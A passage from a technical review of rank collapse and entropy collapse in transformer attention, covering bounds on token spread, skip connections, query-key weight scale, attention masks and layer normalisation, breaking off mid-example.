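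The cubic rate survives this objection. Let $\rho$ be the largest Euclidean distance of any token from the shared row, and use spectral norms for the weights. No entry of $E$ is larger than $\epsilon = \|W^{QK}\|_2\,\rho^2/\sqrt{d_k}$ in absolute value, so each attention weight $A_{ij}$ lies between $e^{-2\epsilon}q_j$ and $e^{2\epsilon}q_j$. If $2\epsilon \le 1.256$, it differs from $q_j$ by at most $4\epsilon q_j$. Summing over the tokens gives

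$$\rho' \le c\,\rho^3, \qquad c = \frac{4\,\|W^{QK}\|_2\,\|W^V\|_2}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

This elementary argument gives a bound of the same form without using the disputed inequality. It applies only to layers where $E$ changes no attention weight by more than a factor of about 3.5.

For a stack of layers, multiply both sides by $\sqrt{c}$, which gives $\sqrt{c}\,\rho' \le (\sqrt{c}\,\rho)^3$. If the same $c$ holds at every layer, then after $L$ layers

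$$\sqrt{c}\,\rho_L \le \left(\sqrt{c}\,\rho_0\right)^{3^L}.$$

Dong and colleagues write the equivalent $c^{(3^L-1)/2}\rho_0^{3^L}$, with their own norm in place of $\rho$. The exponent triples with every layer, and this is what "doubly exponential" means. Whether the bound indicates collapse depends entirely on whether $\sqrt{c}\,\rho_0$ is below 1:

| Layers | Bound if $\sqrt{c}\,\rho_0 = 0.9$ | Bound if $\sqrt{c}\,\rho_0 = 1.1$ |
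|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 2,253 |

The weights and the initial spread therefore have to be small together. Dong and colleagues give the condition $4\beta < \sqrt{d_k}$, where $\beta$ limits the product of the weight norms, and also require the input to have a small spread. The condition on the weights is not enough on its own. With $c = 0.5$ and $\rho_0 = 2$, the weights satisfy it, but $\sqrt{c}\,\rho_0$ is 1.41, so the bound grows with depth.

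### Several heads and many paths

With several heads, each layer adds up the outputs of $H$ separate averages, each with its own weights. Expanding the sums over all layers gives what Dong and colleagues call the path decomposition,

$$X_L = \sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L} \left(A^{h_L}_L \cdots A^{h_1}_1\right) X_0 \left(W^{h_1}_1 \cdots W^{h_L}_L\right).$$

A path picks one head per layer, so a network with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has $H^L$ paths, or about 9 trillion for 12 layers of 12 heads. Each path looks like a single-head network, although its attention matrices depend on representations that all the heads produce together. Biases only add the same row to every token, which does not affect the spread.

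Simple averaging is not enough to prove collapse here, because the heads' value weights can have opposite signs. Suppose one head averages two tokens with weights 0.6 and 0.4 and then multiplies by 5, while a second head averages them uniformly and multiplies by −4. Together they compute

$$5\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix} - 4\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

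and both tokens pass through unchanged. So two heads can undo each other's mixing, which a single head cannot do.

The cubic argument still applies because it concerns how attention weights respond to the tokens. Once the spread is small, all rows within a head are nearly equal, whatever the signs of its value weights. Summing the heads multiplies the constant by at most $H$, so $4\beta H/\sqrt{d_k}$ replaces $4\beta/\sqrt{d_k}$. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but the bound on the total spread falls doubly exponentially if the initial spread is small enough.

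To test how much long paths contribute, Dong and colleagues trained 6-layer networks with skip connections to memorise random labels, sort letters, and find which points lie on a convex hull. They then isolated random sets of paths that pass through the same number of attention layers and measured each set's accuracy. Paths through a single attention layer scored above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks respectively, while long paths did little better than guessing. This fits the theory only loosely, because the paths were trained together, and one that predicts nothing by itself may still improve the combined output.

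### When the bound says nothing

For an ordinary network at initialisation, the bound gives no information about the first layers. Consider a single head with $d = d_k = 512$, 128 tokens whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance one, and normally distributed weights with variance $1/512$. In the norm that Dong and colleagues use, $c$ is about 58 and the initial spread $\rho_0$ is about 204, so $c\rho_0^2$ is about 2.4 million. To bring it below 1, as the bound requires, the initial spread would have to be about 1,550 times smaller.

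The Euclidean version is less extreme but still fails. With $c \approx 0.92$ and $\rho_0 \approx 22.6$, $c\rho_0^2$ is about 470. The norms allow for tokens that point exactly in the directions the weight matrices stretch most, which random tokens don't do. In this network, the worst-case limit on the score differences, $2\epsilon$, is about 118, but a typical score has a standard deviation of only 1.

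Even in the two-token example, the Euclidean bound is pessimistic. With the second coordinate doubled, it guarantees collapse only for $\delta$ below 0.35, but collapse occurs for any starting $\delta$ below 0.74. Dong and colleagues likewise call their condition pessimistic, because they saw collapse far outside the range it covers.

Direct measurements at initialisation support the predicted rate. *On the Role of Hidden States* ran images from the CIFAR-10 dataset through untrained attention-only networks of 1 to 12 layers, and recorded the relative spread of the output in the norm of the theorem:

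| Layers | Relative spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 |
| 2 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.00081 |
| 4 | 0.0000018 |
| 5 to 12 | about 0.0000018 |

If the spread followed a cubic law exactly, its logarithm would triple with each layer. The logarithm grew by a factor of 3.6 from one layer to two, and by a factor of 2.8 from two to three. The plateau from the fourth layer on probably comes from rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. These networks match the theorem's setting closely, though the table covers only one architecture and one dataset.

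Collapse can also be too slow to notice. Dong and colleagues trained a single layer to move two points along two arcs of a circle, giving it the correct positions at every step. They then ran the layer on its own output, which is equivalent to a deep network that repeats one layer. Without a skip connection or a feed-forward part, the two points converged when the hidden dimension was 32, but the convergence was hardly visible at 128. They attribute this to the larger weight norms of wider layers, which raise $\beta$ and weaken the bound.

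### BERT, ALBERT and XLNet without their skip connections

Dong and colleagues also tested three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, both before and after training. They compared the relative spread at each layer in the full model with the spread after removing some of its parts. Without skip connections, all three models collapsed rapidly, and keeping the feed-forward layers did not seem to help.

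Dong and colleagues warn against reading too much into the comparison with feed-forward layers, and expect that the collapse would be slower if the models were retrained. Removing the skip connections from a trained model gives its feed-forward layers inputs very different from those they were trained on. The same caution applies to the DeiT-S measurements of Wang and colleagues, who also removed the skip connections from a trained model because they expected that training one without them would fail. It applies much less to the untrained models, whose random feed-forward layers have not adapted to any particular input. The untrained models are therefore better evidence of what happens at initialisation.

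### Tokens as interacting particles

A separate body of theory treats tokens as particles that attract one another and treats depth as time. In its simplest form, without normalisation, token $i$ moves according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j A_{ij}(t)\, V x_j,$$

where $V$ is the value matrix and the attention weights $A_{ij}(t)$ change as the tokens move. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, study where the particles end up. In one of their settings, each token, after suitable rescaling, eventually stays close to one of a finite set of points. The tokens can thus form several clusters instead of a single one.

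*Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (2026) builds on this work and on a later study of metastability by Geshkovski, Koubbi, Polyanskiy and Rigollet. In a metastable state, clusters persist for a long time before they merge. These states matter because a real network has a limited number of layers and may end while several clusters remain.

These equations describe networks with skip connections. Simulating them means repeatedly moving each token by a small step to $x_i + h\sum_j A_{ij}Vx_j$, and with $h=1$ this is an attention layer with its skip connection. Without the skip connection, a layer replaces the token entirely, so there is no step size to shrink towards continuous motion. The particle theory therefore cannot predict how fast a skipless transformer collapses, or whether its tokens form long-lived clusters first.

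The theory suggests that skip connections may only postpone the merging. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reports tests on two trained language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 2.7B, with their skip connections in place. The tests imitated a much deeper network by repeatedly feeding the final representations back into the first layer. In every case the average angle between the first token and the others went to zero, so the tokens ended up pointing the same way, though the angle doesn't show whether their lengths also matched. At ordinary depths, however, networks with intact skip connections in *Force without transmission* did not collapse under gradually increasing weight decay or larger initial weights.

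### Do transformers have to oversmooth?

In *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) argue that transformers do not inherently average tokens together. They simplify the transformer to a single attention layer with a skip connection, repeated with the same attention matrix $A$ and combined weights $W = W^VW^O$. If $\lambda_A$ is an eigenvalue of $A$ and $\lambda_W$ an eigenvalue of $W$, each layer multiplies the corresponding part of the token representations $X$ by $1+\lambda_W\lambda_A$. The part that all tokens share has $\lambda_A=1$, and every other eigenvalue of $A$ is smaller in absolute value.

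The sign of $\lambda_W$ then determines whether the shared part or the difference between the tokens comes to dominate. For example, the averaging matrix with weights 0.6 and 0.4 has eigenvalues 1 and 0.2. If $\lambda_W=-0.5$, each layer multiplies the shared part by $1-0.5=0.5$ and the difference by $1-0.1=0.9$. After ten layers, about 0.1 per cent of the shared part remains, compared with 35 per cent of the difference, so the tokens have become less alike even though the attention matrix only averages them.

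One set of measurements on trained models, all with skip connections, gave mixed results. Tokens became more alike with depth in four image models trained on ImageNet, but less alike in a small image model trained on CIFAR-100. In a BERT-style language model, the similarity went up and down.

Without the skip connection, the 1 disappears from $1+\lambda_W\lambda_A$ and the argument reverses. At each layer, the shared part in the example shrinks to 0.5 times its previous size and the difference to 0.1 times. For any other nonzero $\lambda_W$, the difference still shrinks fivefold relative to the shared part at each layer, because both are multiplied by the same $\lambda_W$. Dovonon and colleagues prove that in their model, removing the skip connection guarantees collapse. They dispute the claim that all transformers oversmooth, but their result for skipless transformers agrees with that of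 Dong and colleagues.

But the guarantee depends on keeping the attention matrix fixed. In the two-token example with a doubled second coordinate and a start at 0.8, the attention matrix changes at every layer and approaches the identity, so the tokens stay apart without a skip connection. Their second coordinates are exact opposites in that example, but the tokens can stay apart without this symmetry. If we add 0.01 to both second coordinates and start $\delta$ at 1, the part the tokens share settles at about 2 per cent of their difference. A skipless attention layer can therefore avoid merging its tokens if its scores are large enough to concentrate the attention.

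## Setting the scale of the query and key weights

In the two-token example at the end of the previous section, large scores kept the tokens apart because each token scored highest with itself. Random query and key weights do not favour a token's score with itself. Small weights give nearly uniform attention and so rank collapse, while large weights give entropy collapse, in which each token attends to only a few others. The entropy of a row of attention weights, $-\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$, is $\log n$ under uniform attention over $n$ tokens and 0 when one token gets all the weight.

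The weights act through the score variance $v$. If the query and key weights have variances $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_K^2$, and the mean squared entry of a token is $q$, then

$$v = d^2 q^2 \sigma_Q^2\sigma_K^2.$$

The usual variance of $1/d$ therefore gives $v=1$ when $q=1$. Doubling either all the query and key weights or the length of every token multiplies $v$ by 16. A normalisation layer before the attention keeps $q$ at 1. In a vanilla transformer, $q$ can drift from layer to layer, and the score variance drifts with it.

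### How one layer changes the cosine

Suppose that all tokens have length 1, that every pair has the same cosine $c\ge 0$, and that the value and output weights preserve lengths on average. Write $Y=\sum_j A_{ij}^2$ for the sum of squared attention weights in a row, and $O=\sum_j A_{ij}A_{kj}$ for the overlap between the rows of two different tokens. Because each row sums to one, an output token has an average squared length of $c+(1-c)Y$, and two output tokens have an average inner product of $c+(1-c)O$. The new cosine is

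$$c' = \frac{c+(1-c)\,O}{c+(1-c)\,Y}.$$

Giorlandino and Goldt derive their theory from this relation. They call $Y$ the inverse participation ratio, because $1/Y$ is roughly the number of tokens that a row attends to. This number is $n$ under uniform attention and 1 if a single token gets all the weight. Noci and colleagues assume exactly uniform attention, which gives $Y=O=1/n$ and therefore $c'=1$ after one layer, whatever $c$ was before. With any other attention matrix, $c'$ depends on how $Y$ and $O$ vary with the score variance and the context length $n$.

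### The spectral gap

Nait Saada and colleagues study near-uniform attention using the singular values of the attention matrix $A$. Their theorem covers one layer with orthonormal input tokens. As the number of tokens $n$ grows, the largest singular value of $A$ tends to 1 and the second largest approaches $2\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ depends only on the scale of the query and key weights. For normally distributed scores with variance $v$, $\sigma^2 = e^v-1$. With $v=1$ and $n=1{,}024$, the second largest singular value is $2\times1.31/32\approx0.08$.

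The gap appears because $A$ is the uniform matrix, with every entry $1/n$, plus a random remainder. The entries of the uniform matrix all have the same sign, so they add up in one direction and give a single non-zero singular value of 1. The entries of the remainder are about as large, but their signs vary, so they mostly cancel. The layer therefore preserves the size of the component that all tokens share, but shrinks the differences between tokens to a few per cent of their original size.

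The proof treats the exponentials of the scores as independent, but they are dependent because scores in the same row share a query and scores in the same column share a key. For orthonormal tokens, the scores are uncorrelated but still dependent. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2025), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, kept this dependence and let $n$, $d$ and the query length $d_k$ grow in proportion. They confirmed that the largest singular value tends to 1 and that almost all the others are of order $1/\sqrt n$. But they proved that these smaller values extend beyond $2\sigma/\sqrt n$, so 0.08 is an underestimate. For $v=1$ and $n=1{,}024$, solving their limiting law numerically gives an upper edge of about 0.094 if the queries have 1,024 entries, and about 0.18 if they have 64, as in BERT. Their simulations showed a few singular values beyond the edge, which the law does not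 describe.

The gap is thus real but narrower than the original theorem implies, especially in models with short queries. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) also separates the two analyses by whether they retain the dependence between scores. Adding a fixed number of heads does not remove the gap. In *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) found that the combined output of several heads has the same structure, with one large component common to all tokens and many much smaller ones.

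### Collapse with context length

Nait Saada and colleagues use the gap to derive what they call rank collapse in width, where "width" means context length, not vector size. After a single attention layer on orthonormal tokens, the stable rank of the kernel matrix tends to 1 as $n$ grows. They describe this as the tokens' representations converging to a single point.

The cosines do not support that description. For independent normal scores and small enough $v$, $Y\approx e^v/n$ and $O\approx1/n$, so orthogonal tokens leave the layer with

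$$c' \approx e^{-v}.$$

The context length cancels out of the cosine, which at unit score variance is 0.37 for a hundred tokens and for a million. The thousand tokens in the worked example on measurement were in this state, with a stable rank close to 1 although no two of them were nearly parallel. A longer context makes the common direction larger relative to each of the other directions, but it also adds more of those directions, so together they keep the same share of the total size. For orthogonal inputs, then, collapse in width describes the spectrum and gives little information about how alike two tokens are.

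The published rate of this collapse also needs correcting. Nait Saada and colleagues state that the distance of the stable rank from 1 shrinks as $n^{-3}$ for one layer and as $n^{1-4\ell}$ for $\ell$ layers. Their proof takes the largest singular value of $X_\ell$ to grow as $n^\ell$, but their theorem on products of random matrices gives $n^{\ell/2}$. With this power, the rates become $n^{-1}$ and $n^{1-2\ell}$. The worked example, in which tokens have a common cosine of $e^{-1}$, agrees with the slower rate, since the distance there is about $(e-1)^2/n$. At a thousand tokens this is 0.003, whereas $n^{-3}$ would be a billionth.

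Once tokens share a direction, a longer context makes them more alike. If $c$ is above zero, the terms with $Y$ and $O$ in the formula for $c'$ are of order $1/n$ but $c$ is not, so $1-c'$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The first layer creates a common direction, and later layers shrink the remaining differences between tokens, faster when the context is longer. To analyse a stack of layers, Nait Saada and colleagues replace each layer's attention matrix with a fresh random one of the same kind. The product of $\ell$ such matrices then differs from uniform attention by at most about $(2\sigma/\sqrt n)^\ell$. At $n=1{,}024$ and $v=1$, this bound is 0.08 after one layer, 0.007 after two and 0.0006 after three. Quadrupling the context halves the factor for each layer, which makes the three-layer bound eight times smaller.

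The stack model keeps the score variance fixed, although attention becomes more uniform as tokens merge, so it probably understates the collapse in a real network. When Nait Saada and colleagues recomputed the attention from the tokens at each layer, with $n=200$, the attention matrix had a few additional large eigenvalues at intermediate depths but always approached uniform attention eventually.

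They also tested the theorem outside its assumptions. In an untrained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the gap persisted on ordinary text, whose tokens are far from orthogonal. It also persisted in TinyBERT on sequences longer than the model's 312 dimensions, where the tokens cannot all be orthogonal. In both settings the stable rank fell as the text got longer, but this happens at any fixed positive cosine similarity between tokens, so the curves confirm the gap but do not measure how similar the tokens had become.

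### Attention as a Random Energy Model

The theorem on the gap keeps the score variance fixed as the context grows. Attention then eventually always becomes diffuse, so the theory doesn't cover entropy collapse. To find where attention starts to concentrate, we have to let the scores grow with the context.

Giorlandino and Goldt take the right rate of growth from statistical physics. The Random Energy Model, which Bernard Derrida introduced around 1980, is a system with a very large number of states whose energies are independent normal variables. The probability of a state is a normalised exponential of its energy, which is the same form as an attention weight. A row of attention is then a small Random Energy Model in which the tokens are the states and the scores are the energies. The physical model has about $e^N$ states and an energy variance proportional to $N$. Matching $n=e^N$ suggests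 a score variance proportional to $\log n$, and they write

$$v=\beta^2\log n.$$

The number $\beta$ now measures the scale of the query and key weights relative to the context length.

Counting tokens shows why there is a threshold. In a row with orthogonal tokens, roughly $n^{1-u^2/2\beta^2}$ tokens have a score of about $u\log n$, and each contributes $n^u$ to the softmax denominator. Their combined contribution is largest at $u=\beta^2$, where the number of tokens is $n^{1-\beta^2/2}$. If $\beta^2<2$, this number grows without limit as the context gets longer, so the attention spreads over more and more tokens. If $\beta^2>2$, the number is below one, so no token has a score that high, and the few highest scores in the row make up most of the denominator.

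For tokens that are not orthogonal, part of each score is common to the whole row and the softmax ignores it. Only a fraction $1-c$ of the variance affects the weights, so the critical value is

$$\beta_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-c}}$$

when a normalisation layer keeps $q=1$. It is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ for orthogonal tokens and rises as tokens become alike. In the limit of infinite context and infinite width, the inverse participation ratio is

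$$Y=\begin{cases}0, & \beta<\beta_c\\ 1-\beta_c/\beta, & \beta>\beta_c,\end{cases}$$

and the overlap $O$ vanishes on both sides. The update for the mean cosine becomes $c'=c/(c+(1-c)Y)$. Below the threshold this equals 1 for any positive $c$. (A version in the paper's appendix has 1 in place of the first $c$ in the denominator. That must be a misprint, because at $Y=0$ it would leave the cosine unchanged.)

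Plotting $c'$ against $\beta$ and $c$ gives the layer's phase diagram, in which the curve $\beta_c(c)$ separates a region of rank collapse from a region of concentrated attention. Simulations of a single head with 1,024 tokens reproduced both regions, but the transition between them was gradual rather than sharp.

Giorlandino and Goldt attribute the blurring to a second threshold at half the critical value. In a long enough row, the softmax denominator stays close to its mean up to $\beta_c$, but its fluctuations are normally distributed only up to $\beta_c/2$. Above $\beta_c/2$, a few large terms strongly influence the denominator at practical lengths. The predictions for diffuse attention are therefore reliable up to about $\beta=0.7$ for orthogonal tokens. At 1,024 tokens, this corresponds to a score standard deviation of about 1.9, compared with 3.7 at the critical value.

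### Small weights: unit score variance at 1,024 tokens

The natural logarithm of 1,024 is 6.93, so unit score variance means $\beta=1/\sqrt{6.93}\approx0.38$. This is well below both 1.41 and half of it, and the infinite-context theory predicts collapse. For exactly orthogonal tokens its update gives zero divided by zero, so the first layer needs the finite-length values of $Y$ and $O$. For tokens with a common cosine $c$ these are approximately

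$$Y\approx\frac{e^{v(1-c)}}{n},\qquad O\approx\frac{e^{vc(1-c)}}{n}.$$

The first layer takes the cosine from 0 to $e^{-1}\approx0.37$. If a normalisation layer then resets the token lengths, the second gives

$$c'\approx\frac{0.3679+0.0008}{0.3679+0.0012}\approx0.999.$$

Without the reset, the collapse is more complete. The first layer shrinks the squared length of each token to about $e/1024\approx0.0027$, which reduces the score variance in the second layer to about 0.000007. Attention in the second layer is therefore practically uniform, and the cosine ends up within about five billionths of 1.

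The table repeats the calculation for other values of $\beta$, with 1,024 orthogonal tokens and reset lengths. The second column is $1/Y$ in the first layer.

| $\beta$ | Tokens attended to | Cosine after layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 955 | 0.93 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.38 | 377 | 0.37 | 0.999 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 181 | 0.18 | 0.987 | above 0.9999 |
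| 0.7 | 34 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.999 |

The last row is at the edge of the range where the approximation holds, so its values are rough. Raising $\beta$ from 0.38 to 0.7 more than triples the score variance and delays the collapse by about one layer.

Common defaults are even lower. Giorlandino and Goldt put the standard initialisation of their BERT-style model, taken from the Hugging Face library, at $\beta\approx0.02$. That library draws BERT's weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, for which their formula gives a $\beta$ nearer 0.1 at the model's width of 600. At either value, one attention layer without a skip connection would raise the cosine similarity between orthogonal tokens above 0.9.

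### Large weights: attention above the threshold

Now take $\beta=2$ and tokens with a common cosine of 0.2. The critical value is $\sqrt{2/0.8}\approx1.58$, so attention is concentrated, with $Y=1-1.58/2\approx0.21$. Each token attends to about five others. The new cosine is

$$c'=\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times0.21}\approx0.54.$$

After this layer the tokens are more alike but have not collapsed, and the critical value rises to $\sqrt{2/0.46}\approx2.09$. Since $\beta=2$ is now below the threshold, the next layer gives nearly uniform attention and a cosine of 1. This happens even when the token lengths are reset. Without the reset, $\beta$ would be even further below the threshold at the second layer.

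Larger weights postpone the collapse further. A layer above the threshold keeps the tokens apart only while $c<1-2/\beta^2$. Repeating the update, starting from a cosine of 0.2, gives the following results, with score standard deviations for 1,024 tokens.

| $\beta$ | Standard deviation of scores | Tokens attended to in layer 1 | Layer at which the cosine reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 2 |
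| 3 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 10 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 18 |

These depths are probably overestimates for real sequences. Tokens with similar representations have similar queries, so at practical lengths they often attend mostly to the same key. This overlap vanishes only in an infinite context. Even if the figures are accurate, keeping tokens distinct for 17 layers requires almost every token to copy one other token, which is determined by the random weights.

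Such a pattern is hard to undo through training. Giorlandino and Goldt trained a one-layer transformer to fill in masked words in TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, using a range of initial values of $\beta$. Models with small query and key weights started with diffuse attention, which became more differentiated during training. In models with large weights, the entropy of the attention quickly fell to almost zero and the test loss stayed high. Lowering the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.0001 only partly helped, so the failure depends on the learning rate as well as the initialisation.

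They also trained deeper models at $\beta=1.8$, which failed at all three strengths of skip connection tried. The main text gives the depth of these models as 60 layers, but the appendix gives it as 12, which they chose to rule out rank collapse as the cause. All these networks had skip connections, so the experiments separate entropy collapse from rank collapse but do not show how a skipless transformer with large weights would train. It would lack the extra path through which the other networks could pass on information lost in attention.

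### What each theory assumes

Noci and colleagues assume exactly uniform attention, which is the limit as the attention scores shrink to zero. This simplifies the calculation but removes any effect of the scale of the query and key weights. Nait Saada and colleagues object that the assumption takes for granted the near-uniformity that needs explaining.

Another simplification averages the numerator and the denominator of the softmax separately. According to Giorlandino and Goldt, Cowsik and colleagues (2024) do this. The finite-length formulas for $Y$ and $O$ above also use it. It works when many tokens contribute to the denominator and fails when a few dominate. For orthogonal tokens it gives $Y=n^{\beta^2-1}$, which exceeds 1 when $\beta>1$. This is impossible, because the attention weights in a row sum to one and so their squares cannot sum to more than 1. An analysis based on this simplification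 will miss entropy collapse.

Nait Saada and colleagues' model, which uses independent random entries, allows a finite score variance and shows the effect of context length, but it misplaces the edge of the spectrum and does not track how the geometry of the tokens changes from layer to layer. Giorlandino and Goldt's model keeps the correlations between scores that arise from similar tokens, and it can describe both kinds of collapse. But it requires an infinite context and assumes that all pairs of tokens have nearly the same cosine similarity. Repeated words and shared prefixes violate that assumption in real text.

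The theories agree more closely on the threshold than these differences suggest. Hayase and colleagues proved their result for a fixed score variance, but they argue informally that it should stop holding once the standard deviation of the scores grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$, the scale Giorlandino and Goldt use. In their simulations with 1,000 tokens, the second singular value began to rise noticeably at a score standard deviation of about 1, and the largest departed from 1 at a score standard deviation of about 2, close to the half-critical value of 1.9. No rigorous result yet covers the range between half the critical value and the critical value at realistic sequence lengths, where attention is neither diffuse nor concentrated on a few tokens.

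### What the weight scale can and cannot do

In the formula for $c'$, $O$ is never negative and $Y$ is never above 1, so $c'\ge c$ whatever the scale of the query and key weights. If the value weights are random and every pair of tokens has the same non-negative cosine, an attention layer without a skip connection cannot make the tokens less alike on average. The scale affects only how fast the cosine rises.

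Very large weights come closest to stopping the rise, but they lose information in another way. At a score standard deviation of 50, Hayase and colleagues found that attention behaves like a random choice of one key for each token. When each of $n$ tokens is matched at random to one of $n$ keys, about 37 per cent of the keys go unmatched, and their tokens disappear from the sequence. Tokens matched to the same key become identical and, without a causal mask, remain so. The number of distinct tokens therefore falls by about 37 per cent per layer, from 1,024 to 647 after one layer and to about ten after ten layers. The average cosine barely reflects the early losses because most remaining pairs are still far apart.

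A moderate scale can preserve useful differences between tokens in a network of two or three layers, but in a deep network it can only change the layer at which they are lost. The cosine stays constant if $Y=1$ and $O=0$, which means every token attends to exactly one token and no two attend to the same one. The simplest such pattern has each token attend to itself. Independent random query and key weights almost never produce it at any scale, because the scale determines how sharply a token attends but not where.

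## Accounting for masks, normalisation, feed-forward layers and weak skips

The calculations so far cover attention layers in which every token can attend to every other. A real block also has normalisation layers, a feed-forward layer and often a mask. With random weights, these parts change how fast tokens merge, but in the cases worked out below none of them stops tokens merging in a deep network. A skip connection can stop it if the connection is strong enough for the network's depth.

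### Masks

A mask can restrict which tokens a token attends to, even when random query and key weights cannot direct its attention. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) treats a mask as a directed graph, with an arrow from token $j$ to token $i$ if $i$ may attend to $j$. A centre node is a token that can reach every other token by following the arrows. The radius $r$ is the smallest number of steps within which some centre node can reach every token.

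| Mask | Centre nodes | Radius for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | every token | 1 |
| Causal | the first token | 1 |
| Each token sees itself and one neighbour on each side | every token | 64 |
| Each token sees itself and the one before it | the first token | 127 |

They prove that a single centre node is enough for collapse, provided that every token can attend to itself, the query and key weights are bounded, and the products of the value matrices stay bounded. If every permitted attention weight is at least $\varepsilon$, the token spread after $t$ layers is at most

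$$C\,(1-\varepsilon^r)^{t/r}.$$

The argument for full attention also applies here, taking $r$ layers at a time. After $r$ layers, every token contains a share of at least $\varepsilon^r$ of the centre token's vector, so the range of values shrinks to at most $1-\varepsilon^r$ times its previous size.

The bound is too loose to predict the depth at which tokens collapse. Uniform full attention over 128 tokens has $\varepsilon=1/128$, so the bound guarantees a reduction of less than 1 per cent per layer, although the tokens actually collapse completely after one. For the window of three tokens, $\varepsilon^r$ is about $3\times10^{-31}$. By direct calculation with uniform weights in that window, the difference between the two ends of the sequence takes about 5,000 layers to fall to 37 per cent of its size. After 12 layers, each token has mixed mainly with those up to about three positions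 away, so neighbours have become alike but distant tokens remain distinct.

If a mask has no centre node, groups of tokens can collapse separately. For example, if two documents share one sequence and the mask blocks attention between them, the tokens in each document converge to that document's own vector. The average cosine similarity over the whole sequence then hides the collapse, so one should measure each document separately.

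The cubic bound of Dong and colleagues does not apply under a causal mask, because their proof requires every token to attend to every other. The collapse is also no longer doubly exponential. As tokens merge, each one's attention becomes uniform over itself and the tokens before it. The second token then gives half its weight to the first and half to itself, so averaging only halves the difference between them at each layer. On a logarithmic plot, the collapse eventually follows a straight line instead of bending downwards.

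With a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so averaging never changes it, and every other token converges to it as depth increases. Tokens late in the sequence become similar to one another after far fewer layers, because they average over nearly the same set. The table shows how 1,000 initially orthonormal tokens change through layers of uniform causal attention.

| Layers | Cosine, positions 500 and 1,000 | Cosine, positions 1 and 1,000 | Weight of the first token in the last |
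|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The first input token makes up more than half of the last position only after eight layers. This reconciles two results that seem to conflict. Wu and colleagues fix the length and find that the whole sequence collapses as depth grows. Giorlandino and Goldt let the length grow at fixed depth, and find that collapse occurs only among later tokens because early ones have access to too little of the sequence. Their theory for causal models therefore describes only late positions.

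Wu and colleagues tested the four masks in the table on BERT models reduced to their attention layers, using 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens. The spread fell exponentially under every mask, but more slowly under the local ones. They plotted the absolute spread, which also falls when weights shrink the vectors. With BERT's usual standard deviation of 0.02 for initial weights and width of 768, the value and output matrices together multiply vector lengths by about 0.31 per layer. This shrinkage affects all the masks equally, so they can still be compared, but the measured rates may overstate how quickly tokens merge in untrained models.

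### The dispute over layer normalisation

Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalisation plays no role in rank collapse. They wrote the normalised output of an attention layer as

$$(AXW - \mathbf{1}b^\top)\,D^{-1},$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of standard deviations. The weights $W$ can absorb $D^{-1}$, which leaves an attention layer of the original form. Since multiplication from the right cannot raise the rank of a matrix, they concluded that normalisation does not mitigate collapse.

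Wu and colleagues point out that $D$ is on the wrong side. Tokens are the rows of $X$, so dividing each token by its own size multiplies from the left:

$$X' = D^{-1}AXW.$$

The diagonal matrix is on the left, where it rescales each token by a different amount, and $W$ cannot absorb it because $AX$ stands in between. $W$ could absorb a diagonal matrix on the right, which would rescale each feature by the same amount for every token. Even if $W$ could absorb the matrix on the left, the original argument would have another weakness, because the new weights might be too large for the bound on the spread to apply.

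Multiplying from the left by an invertible matrix does not change the rank either. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) uses this to defend the conclusion, with a theorem that layer normalisation preserves rank exactly under four mild conditions. The theorem is correct for the ordinary matrix rank when the normalisation layer has no bias. It is false for the affine rank, which it also covers and which is the dimension of the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that contains all the tokens. For example, the tokens $(0,-2,2)$, $(1,-1,0)$ and $(2,0,-2)$ meet all four conditions and lie on a straight line. Layer normalisation moves them to $(0,-1,1)$, $(1,-1,0)$ and $(1,0,-1)$, each times 1.22. These points lie on a circle, so no straight line contains all three, and the affine rank rises from one to two.

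This dispute is about whether tokens converge, which the exact rank does not measure. Here, convergence depends on the value weights.

Orthogonal value matrices rotate all tokens together and preserve the angles between them. Wu and colleagues prove that in this case the tokens still converge exponentially to one point, even with normalisation, if no two tokens start with a negative cosine between them and the mask has a centre node. The bound on the spread becomes $C(1-\varepsilon^{2r})^{t/2r}$. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (Arangath Joseph, Zeilinger and colleagues, 2024) restates this result but calls $r$ the diameter of the graph, the longest distance between any two tokens. However, $r$ has to be the radius, because under a causal mask nothing flows from later tokens to the first, which makes the diameter infinite.

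Other value matrices can prevent collapse. The counterexample by Wu and colleagues has two tokens under a causal mask. The query and key weights are zero, so the second token averages itself and the first equally. Every layer uses the same value matrix,

$$W^V = \begin{pmatrix}1&w\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad w>1,$$

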